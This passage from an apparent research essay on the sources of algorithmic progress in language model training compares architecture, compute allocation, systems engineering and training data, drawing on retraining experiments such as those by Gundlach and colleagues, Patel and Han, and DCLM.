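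The transformer suits these chips better than the LSTM. An LSTM must finish updating its summary for one token before it can process the next, so a text of 4,096 tokens requires 4,096 sequential steps. During training, a transformer already has the whole text and can process all 4,096 positions at once, one layer after another. The *Olmix* model has 16 layers, so it needs 16 main steps, each consisting largely of matrix multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel. An LSTM can process many texts in parallel, but each text still requires one step per token.

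Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore take very different amounts of time to train. A developer with a fixed deadline can train a transformer on more chips at once and so use more training compute. A historical regression then attributes part of the transformer's benefit to scale.

The transformer has another advantage besides parallelism, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as FLOP increase. But their experiment cannot show how much the choice of hardware influenced the outcome. Companies have spent years designing chips and software for large matrix multiplications, and nobody knows how well a recurrent network would perform after a similar investment in hardware for sequential work.

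Memory limits can also make an architectural change worthwhile. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that attention needs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that it gave no training gain in a 165-million-parameter model. Early tests of the technique also used small models, which memory rarely constrained, so its value was not obvious. As models grew, developers adopted it in large language models such as PaLM and Falcon.

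### FlashAttention and the value of systems engineering

Engineers can also fit an existing architecture to the hardware without changing what it computes. Attention compares each token with the others, so a text of 4,096 tokens can produce nearly 17 million scores in a single attention operation. A straightforward program writes these scores to the chip's main memory and then reads them back, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

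FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, processes attention scores in blocks that fit in a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units. It keeps running totals, so it never stores the full set of scores, and the result is the same apart from rounding. During training, it recomputes some scores because that is faster than fetching stored values. In some setups, training became about three times faster with no reduction in FLOP.

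Researchers disagree about how much systems engineering, such as FlashAttention, better parallelization and smaller number formats, has contributed overall. One estimate is up to 20×. Critics argue for about 2×, because utilization in well-documented large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years.

The disagreement comes largely from different baselines. A gain of 20× is plausible if one compares a hasty first program with a highly optimized one on the same chips. Utilization figures measure each year's program on that year's hardware, and larger clusters lose more time moving data between chips. Engineers may therefore have to improve their software a great deal just to keep utilization constant. Utilization also does not capture the benefit of smaller number formats, which raise the peak speed.

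The 2× figure is the better estimate of how much utilization contributed to the growth in training compute. It is consistent with Epoch AI's trend of 1.1× a year, which comes to about 1.8× over six years. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a run that already achieves 40% can gain at most another 2.5×.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, was designed around restricted hardware. US export controls prevented DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Josephson compares the model's final training run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, and Llama took about 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many.

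Several design choices reduced the hardware DeepSeek-V3 needed. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic over the slower connections between servers. A compressed form of attention saves memory, and training used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic.

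Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the Llama model, about 11 times as many. The ratio of chip-hours is about the same, so both runs did about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. DeepSeek therefore used fewer chip-hours because its run took fewer operations, rather than because its chips did more per hour. Its 8-bit arithmetic and communication methods may still have been essential, since without them the H800s might have been slower than Meta's H100s.

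The 11-fold difference in chip-hours cannot be attributed to DeepSeek's architecture alone, because the comparison does not hold capability constant and the models also differed in data, training recipe and training after the main run. Even if the models were equally capable, the gain of about 2× that Gundlach and colleagues use for a mixture of experts would explain only 29% of the difference on a log scale. DeepSeek's chip-hours also cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to the design. To isolate the architecture's effect, researchers would have to train a conventional transformer on DeepSeek's data, with an equally well-tuned recipe, and measure how much compute it needed to match DeepSeek-V3.

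## Retraining old and new architectures at equal compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same text with the same tokenizer, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. This kind of comparison is missing for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, which are far larger than the models they trained. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

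### Removing one change at a time

The researchers began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. For each variant they tried several learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Part of the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each main operation | Normalization after it | Architecture | 1.87× |
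| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | Training recipe | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | Architecture | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | Architecture | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | Architecture | 1.09× |
| Cosine or linear learning-rate decay | Inverse square-root decay | Training recipe | under 1.05× |

Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network, which keeps training stable. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and the activation is the nonlinear step in each layer. SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight.

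All of these gains are below 2×, and some are uncertain. Other researchers have found gains of 10–30% and of 70% from rotary encoding, compared with 44% here. Gundlach and colleagues expect the effect to depend on text length.

Multiplying the separate gains also overstates the total. The product, including the step from an LSTM to a 2017-style transformer, is 21.7×, but the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. One reason is that a component's value depends on the rest of the system. For example, Adam-type optimizers help transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp.

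Even the combined figure depends on how one measures it. Lines fitted through training runs of many sizes give the combined 7.9× and the 1.33× for the four changes that followed the original transformer. Individual training curves give 5.9× and 2.7×. The later changes could therefore be worth twice as much as in the main account, though still far less than the historical estimates would require.

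### How the gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at a range of sizes to find out whether the gains change with scale. The designs were an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a transformer with the older normalization, activation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to about 20 million. Each model received 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

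The loss of the 2017-style transformer fell with an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. Most of the difference in slope between the LSTM and the modern transformer therefore came from the move to the transformer, and little came from later refinements. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on the slope.

To match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.39, the ratio of the two scaling exponents (0.093/0.067). Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

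The researchers subtract an irreducible loss of 1.9 before comparing the designs. The transformer's gain is 7.9× at a remaining loss of 3.4 (the raw loss of 5.3 used in the earlier tests) and 29× at 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77×.

The 29× figure already seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted line, an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a remaining loss of 2.5, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, as estimated by the 6ND rule. The transformer reached that loss well within the range of its own runs.

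### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second large gain came from a change in how developers use their compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws which implied that most extra compute should go into a larger model, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of compute and training tokens as the 0.27 power.

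Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. This is often called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier rule to experiments that were small, left some parameters out of the count and used the same length of learning-rate warm-up for every model.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this rebalancing without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is correct and compared the two ways of dividing the same budget. The following calculation uses their constants and a budget of 10²² FLOP.

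| | Kaplan allocation | Chinchilla allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 41 billion | 5 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 320 billion |
| Loss above the irreducible part | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The better allocation could reach the worse allocation's loss of 0.54 with about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of 3.4×. This gain also depends on scale, because the two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and then diverge, not because of a steady difference in exponents. The same formula gives a gain of 1.8× at 10²¹ FLOP and 7.3× at 10²³.

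Rebalancing changes a model's size but not its type of network or operations, so it is not an architectural improvement in the usual sense. A developer could apply it to an existing design as soon as the better rule was known.

### The total for 2023

To estimate how much algorithms had improved by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to the typical training compute of notable models in that year. They combined the results with their own small-scale measurements and figures from the literature, and estimated a total improvement of 3,360× relative to an LSTM.

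| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Gain in powers of ten | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer, with Kaplan allocation | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic, so the transformer's is log 352 divided by log 3,360. The last group's gain is about 2× for mixture of experts multiplied by 1.33× for refinements to the transformer. On this account, architecture accounts for most of the measured algorithmic progress, and the transformer for nearly all of architecture's part.

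Commentary on the paper often gives larger totals because the first version put the gain at 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives the 6,930× figure. The 21,400× figure appears in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought.

The current total is about 6.5 times smaller than the historical regression's estimate of 22,000×. Better data, tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the gap, or the regression estimate could be too high.

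The two methods' estimates differ much more for the transformer. A gain of 3.7× from rebalancing corresponds to a budget of roughly 10²² FLOP in the formula above. At that budget, Ho and colleagues' regression put the transformer's gain at only 6.6×, about a fiftieth of the 352×. The regression let transformers' avoidable loss be lower by a constant percentage but gave them the same scaling exponents as recurrent networks. It could not represent an advantage that widens with compute, so any such advantage had to appear as general progress over time or as a benefit of scale.

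Combined with the million-fold growth in training compute from 2014 to 2023, the 352× figure implies that the transformer accounts for about 27% of the growth in effective compute, whereas the regression implied about 8%. The 27% estimate is valid only if the LSTM's line continues with the same slope for another five orders of magnitude.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The fitted lines match the small training runs closely, with statistical errors of at most 0.001 in each exponent. But the LSTM's and transformer's exponents differ by only 0.026, and the extrapolation magnifies any error in that difference. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the 2023 total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

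Another version of the test, which changes the slope without adjusting the rest of the formula, gives a range from 17× to 2.16 million×. This range is less informative because that version also changes the predicted losses at the scales where the researchers have measurements. In both versions the transformer and the rebalancing account for most of the gain, so the ranking of the causes is more certain than the size of the total gain.

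Any error in the exponent most likely comes from how the LSTMs were trained. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues adapted a strong 2017 recipe, tuned the learning rate at many sizes and checked that two layers did worse than one. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. An improvement that large suggests that other settings could matter too. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more extensive search could narrow the gap or even change its slope.

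Some choices in the experiment may have favored one design over the other. The LSTM's training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made longer patterns harder to learn. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant text. The experiment also left out recurrent networks developed after 2018, some of which might scale better than the LSTM that the transformer replaced.

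All the runs used text from a single web dataset, C4, and none tested the effect of data quality. Exponents can differ between datasets and tokenizers. One group found values of 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers, close to the 0.093 here, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. That variation is larger than the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. It would matter less if changing the data shifted both exponents equally, but one dataset isn't enough to test this.

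Better data may also explain part of the remaining 6.5×. The DCLM paper claims a 10× gain in training efficiency from its filtered dataset, though most common web datasets in its comparison were within 3× of one another.

### Other tests of architectural changes

Larger experiments support the finding that most refinements to the transformer bring little improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed changes in a 223-million-parameter model. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. Most changes did not meaningfully improve the model. Those that did were mostly small, such as a new activation function, or made the model slower or larger, or came from the same codebase used for the tests.

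The last group suggests that a reported gain can depend on details of the software. The fixed settings may also have hidden some gains. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, mainly by using fewer repetitions and a slightly larger model. The ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.182 at the same stage, so tuning closed more than half of the gap. Improving an LSTM's imperfect recipe could likewise narrow its gap with the transformer without closing it.

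Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They compared 19 modifications with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters, which they count as one of their 20 methods. Each run trained on 23 billion tokens and used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the compute of the largest run by Gundlach and colleagues. They measured performance by average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

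The standard model averaged 48.3%, and its score varied by about 0.2 percentage points across random seeds. After a statistical correction for 19 comparisons, only two modifications were clearly better than the standard model, and five were clearly worse. Softpick, which gives zero attention to tokens whose attention weight is below average, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where normalization takes place, gained 0.7.

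When Zhao and colleagues moved to three billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three random seeds. The modifications that did train helped or hurt as before, but the ranking of the better ones changed. The tests used the same training recipe for every design, so better tuning might have allowed HybridNorm to train.

These results also show that loss can be a misleading measure of progress. One modification replaced the softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to one, with a function that weighs each token separately. The modified model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Most other modifications showed no such mismatch, and those that did mostly changed attention. Moving from an LSTM to a transformer replaces recurrence with attention, so the improvement in loss may differ considerably from the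 improvement in useful abilities.

None of this shows whether architecture can change the slope of a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the width and depth of a transformer had little effect on loss over a wide range of scales. That result covers only transformers, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from other types of network.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten types of network, including transformer variants, convolutional networks and a mixture of experts. They trained models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters and fitted a line to each type's performance as the number of operations increased. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.32 for one type of convolutional network and 0.25 for the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute.

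One of the ten, the Evolved Transformer, came from an architecture search. Its loss was slightly better than the ordinary transformer's at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but worse at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used somewhat more operations at that size.

This supports the claim that architectures can scale differently, but it does not replicate the LSTM result, because Tay and colleagues did not test an LSTM. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger models did not receive more data, and their slopes are not comparable with the exponents above. They found no alternative that scaled better than the ordinary transformer. Their results are evidence that an architecture can make scaling worse, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured an improvement over an older design.

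A 2025 preprint by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago distinguishes between improvements that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. Josephson, a co-author, reports a combined gain of about 3.5× from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a 165-million-parameter model. The group put the transformer's gain at 10–50× at large scale, based on the literature. They estimate that improvements that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

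The split agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, but it is weaker evidence because the classification of improvements came from tests at one size and a literature review, not from measurements of how each gain changed with scale. The 3.5× figure is also hard to compare with the others because FlashAttention saves time rather than FLOP.

### Growth that depends on the baseline

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers to show how much the choice of baseline affects the measured rate of progress. Only the compute budget changes across the series, growing at the historical rate of about 4.2× a year.

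Compared with LSTMs, these models show algorithmic progress of about 63% a year, which would make the measured gain more than 11 times larger after five years. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the same models show a constant gain of 2× and therefore no progress.

Both measurements are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much the move to transformers is worth at today's compute budgets, while the comparison with dense transformers is more relevant to whether researchers are still finding better methods.

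A historical trend can therefore look like a steady flow of inventions when much of it comes from using a few inventions at larger scale. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought finds that the 21,400× gain by 2025 falls to 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time for algorithmic efficiency rises from about 7 months to 13, and even this slower progress comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM. How far this dependence on scale would limit runaway progress with fixed hardware depends on what improvements remain to be found.

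The choice of budget has a similar effect on the total. The 3,360× applies to runs of roughly 10²² FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴. At that budget, the fitted lines would put the transformer's gain over an LSTM in the tens of thousands. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale to test the prediction.

### Whether the gain from mixture of experts also grows

The example above assumes that a mixture of experts gives a 2× gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from earlier comparisons, most of which found gains of 2× or less. One study found a larger gain, but it did not compare models at equal FLOP.

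The experiments described above give some idea of the gain at modest scale. In Narang and colleagues' 223-million-parameter setting, a mixture of experts lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.785 with about 5% more operations. SwiGLU, a simple change of activation function, lowered it to 1.789. The Switch Transformer, a simpler mixture of experts that sends each token to a single expert, reached 1.758.

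Tay and colleagues trained Switch Transformers at several sizes, which allows comparison with ordinary transformers of equal loss. Interpolating between their results gives a gain of about 1.2× for the smallest model, 1.8× for a middle-sized one and 1.9× for the second largest. The largest model did worse than the second largest, but the researchers say they scaled it poorly and advise readers not to rely on it. The results are consistent with a gain that rises with model size and then levels off near 2×, but they come from too few models, with too little tuning, to establish that.

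Forethought argues that the gain is larger and keeps growing, citing two other papers in which it increases with compute. By Forethought's account, *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7× over dense models at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

The two estimates do not fit on a single curve, since the larger gain is at the smaller budget. The measured gain from a mixture of experts depends on the number and size of its experts, how many of them each token uses, and how well the researchers tuned the dense model used for comparison. Both estimates show a trend in the same direction, but the size of the gain at any given budget remains uncertain.

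If a mixture of experts were worth 7× instead of 2× at 2023 budgets, the total of 3,360× would rise to about 11,800×, and the share due to the original transformer would fall from 72% to 63%. But Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the better ways of scaling the number of experts came after the period they studied. Those gains would belong to more recent models. On a log scale, a gain of 2× explains 29% of the 11-fold difference in chip-hours between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and a gain of 7× would explain 81%.

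## Experiments that separate architecture from training recipe and data

The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues could not measure how much better data contributes. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He says that two recent changes in method with large effects depend heavily on their datasets: reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and an extra stage of training on selected data. He thinks better data matters far more than most other changes, including new optimizers and better mixtures of experts.

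Millidge's main example compares two language models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their architectures and training setups are practically identical, but that Qwen3 performs far better because of its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, and Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. As further evidence for the role of data, he cites Scale AI and Surge AI, data-labelling companies that each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories.

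This evidence is suggestive at best. Qwen3 was also trained on more data, which takes more compute. Spending on data shows only that laboratories expect it to help. Millidge says that his view rests on experience and that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes taking an architecture and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, and training each on 2022 data and on 2025 data with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

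### Seven years of models and data

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a version of this test on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public "model recipe" and one public text corpus. A recipe combines the architecture with the optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule and other training choices. The earliest recipe is from OpenAI's GPT-2, and the latest is from OLMo-2, a model by the research institute Ai2.

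The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of text that a trained classifier selected from scrapes of the whole web as likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size. They tuned the learning rate for most recipes by testing several model sizes and fitting a formula to the results, but used Ai2's published settings for OLMo-2.

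They compared the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models were trained on different text and so could not be compared by their loss on it. To calculate each gain, they used the older version's score at a given budget as the target.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year (interval) | Yearly gain compounded over six years |
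|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57×) | 11.9× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29×) | 3.6× |
| Both | | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) | 15× |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better model recipes. The intervals cover one standard deviation, and Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty for model recipes to be larger because they tuned few settings besides the learning rate.

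The result agrees with Patel's earlier argument in *The sample efficiency black hole*. He argued that laboratories can catch up quickly because they can copy data from a rival's public model by distillation, but cannot copy its training tricks this way.

### Architecture's part of the 3.7×

Architecture accounts for only part of the 3.7×. Between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, developers changed both the architecture (position encoding, activation and normalization) and the training recipe (optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule). Patel and Han did not train GPT-2's architecture with OLMo-2's training recipe, which would have separated the two effects.

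The single-component tests by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough guess at architecture's share of the 3.7×. GPT-2 already placed normalization before each main operation, so the relevant architectural changes are rotary position encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Their gains multiply to 1.8×, a little under half of the 3.7× on a log scale. The guess is probably high, because such gains shrink when the changes are combined. It also applies gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in loss to a result that Patel and Han measured in test scores.

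The experiment covers changes since 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM, so it measures only the value of refining the transformer.

### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then fitted a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points to the score, regardless of which ones are combined. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so a better recipe does not need a particular corpus to be useful.

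In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets under different training settings and similarly found that improvements in the dataset were largely independent of the settings.

The remaining 12% of the variance includes both interactions and noise, which Patel and Han could not separate because they trained each combination only once. This remainder could still matter, because the formula's typical error is about a third as large as the typical spread in scores (the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35).

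A second result fits less well with independence. If the two compute savings were fully independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years, or 11× to 20× using the ends of the interval. Patel and Han got the joint gain by comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair. They note that it is not the product of the separate gains but do not explain the difference.

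One possible explanation is that the improvements overlap. For example, a good recipe may help more when the text is poor than when it is already good. If both separate gains started from the 2019 pair, new data alone saved 12× and the new recipe then added 1.25×. In the opposite order, the recipe saved 3.7× and data then added about 4.1×. Averaging the two orders on a log scale, as Shapley's method does, attributes 72% of the joint gain to data and 28% to the model recipe.

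The improvements might also be independent when measured in points but not when measured in compute. Suppose new data adds 5.4 points, a new recipe adds 2.8 and both together add 8.2. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points with either change alone, the data cuts the compute needed to reach the old score by 12× and the recipe cuts it by 3.6×. If a tenfold increase adds 7 points with both changes, they cut it by only about 15×. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this the 88% and the 15× could both be right.

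Noise is a third possibility, because the joint figure depends heavily on the models at the two ends of the period. The 15× therefore shows that one cannot multiply the published gains to get a total. To find out whether a particular change in architecture conflicts with a particular change in data, researchers would still need repeated runs of all four combinations of old and new architecture and data, at several budgets.

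Even the total is well below the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, though it lies just inside their interval. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to the small scale of their runs and to changes that help mainly with long texts. The two studies also used different measures, and the period Ho and colleagues covered includes the introduction of the transformer.

### The effect of the test

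The choice of test can change which recipe looks better. In the experiment, the GPT-NeoX recipe, which is newer than GPT-2's, did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller compute budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han suspect noise in the test scores, because GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on a separate educational corpus.

The Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, so it may not measure much of what a model learns from the Pile. A programming test could have ranked the Pile higher. Patel and Han also had to extrapolate the gains for GPT-NeoX and the Pile, so those figures are less certain.

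Progress measured by loss, or prediction error, can look very different from progress measured by tests. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well the company's models predict a private dataset they were not trained on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison, but OpenAI also says that teaching a model to reason at length greatly increases its capabilities without lowering its loss. Loss is therefore a poor measure of how much data that teaches such skills contributes.

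### Comparing datasets under a fixed recipe

Li and colleagues tested training data at much larger compute budgets than Patel and Han. In their benchmark, DCLM, participants choose the training text, and the organizers fix the architecture and training recipe. The five standard compute budgets range from 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice Patel and Han's largest, to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

The table gives results for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which takes 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. The models in the last four rows were trained on the documents that a simple classifier rated highest in a reproduction of the RefinedWeb dataset.

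| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Top 10%, Wikipedia as the example of good text | 35.7 |
| Top 20%, instructions and explanations as the example | 38.7 |
| Top 15%, instructions and explanations as the example | 39.8 |
| Top 10%, instructions and explanations as the example | 41.0 |

These differences come from the text alone, and are large for models with the same architecture, size and compute. The best filter favors text that resembles answers to questions, which supports Millidge's claim that data helps most when it resembles the tasks. Adding sources usually considered high quality, such as Wikipedia and books, to the filtered web text lowered the average score in a smaller model, although it helped with poorer web datasets.

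In another comparison, a model trained on 138 billion tokens of the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1, while the same model trained on 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset, scored 41.9. Matching FineWeb-Edu's score with DCLM-Baseline would therefore take less than half the training compute.

Comparisons with company models give larger figures but control for fewer differences. After 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a model beat Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with a seventh of the compute. The 7× saving depends on the test, because the same model scored almost the same as Llama 2 7B on the 22 tasks (48.9 against 49.2) and worse on the full set of 53 (31.8 against 34.1). A longer training run came close to Llama 3 8B on all three measures with 6.6 times less compute.

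To check whether small experiments can identify the best data, Li and colleagues also ranked ten methods of choosing data at several model sizes. Results at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 6.9 billion, and results at 2.8 billion had a correlation of 0.98. Small runs are therefore a good guide to which of these datasets is better, but the correlations do not show that a 12× gain stays at 12× in larger models.

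### Whether filtering still helps at larger budgets

Patel and Han suspect that the gain from data would be smaller in large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text displaces something useful, but a large one may have room for both. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by fixing the amount of raw text and increasing compute until performance stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

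The researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions. They then trained models of various sizes, often with many passes through the same text, and measured average loss on three other datasets. Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had about 330 million parameters or more. With a 15-million-parameter model, there was no sign that unfiltered text would overtake most of the filtered versions.

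Part of the explanation is that the strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, about 14 million tokens, so a long run had to repeat the same documents many times. The discarded text contained new material that the larger models could learn from.

Mohri and colleagues found that adding even documents with their words in random order eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters in most cases. Words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together, which may have been enough for the model to learn that they are connected. The researchers also prove, in a simple mathematical model, that a network with enough capacity can learn unrelated tasks without interference, while a smaller one must sacrifice accuracy on some of them.

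The compute at which filtering stops helping rises quickly with the amount of text available. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's raw collection. At that size, they estimate, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's method at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The estimate extrapolates across a 24,000-fold increase in text, so it could be far off.

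Filtering should therefore still be useful at present budgets, and other recent evidence supports this. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared a new filter with random selection from three web datasets, using 172 billion training tokens per model. Models trained on the filtered text scored significantly better on eight common tests. Mohri and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering improved test scores but not loss on high-quality text, so measuring loss, as they do, may understate filtering's usefulness.

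Some data improvements could keep their value even if filtering helped less. New sources, better extraction of text from web pages and synthetic examples add information instead of discarding it. A larger corpus also becomes more valuable as compute budgets grow. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText could supply without repetition. A run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. Patel and Han's largest runs were too small to show this advantage of newer, larger corpora.

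### What small runs miss about models

The gain from model recipes may also grow with scale, as Forethought argues the gain from mixtures of experts does. If so, and if the benefit of filtering shrinks, the threefold lead of data over models at 10¹⁹ FLOP would narrow at larger budgets and might reverse.

Patel and Han also think the main contribution of model research may have been to make large runs possible at all. As developers add parameters, chips and longer texts, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down until it is impractical. Better normalization and initialization, mixtures of experts, cheaper forms of attention and FlashAttention help to remove these limits. An older recipe that works at 10¹⁹ FLOP may fail at 10²⁵, and a compute-equivalent gain measured at the smaller budget doesn't include the newer recipe's ability to work at the larger one.

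The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The closest evidence is that Patel and Han's own version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. The experiment also does not measure changes that make a finished model more efficient to run, such as the memory-saving attention in Llama 3.

### An inventory of innovations

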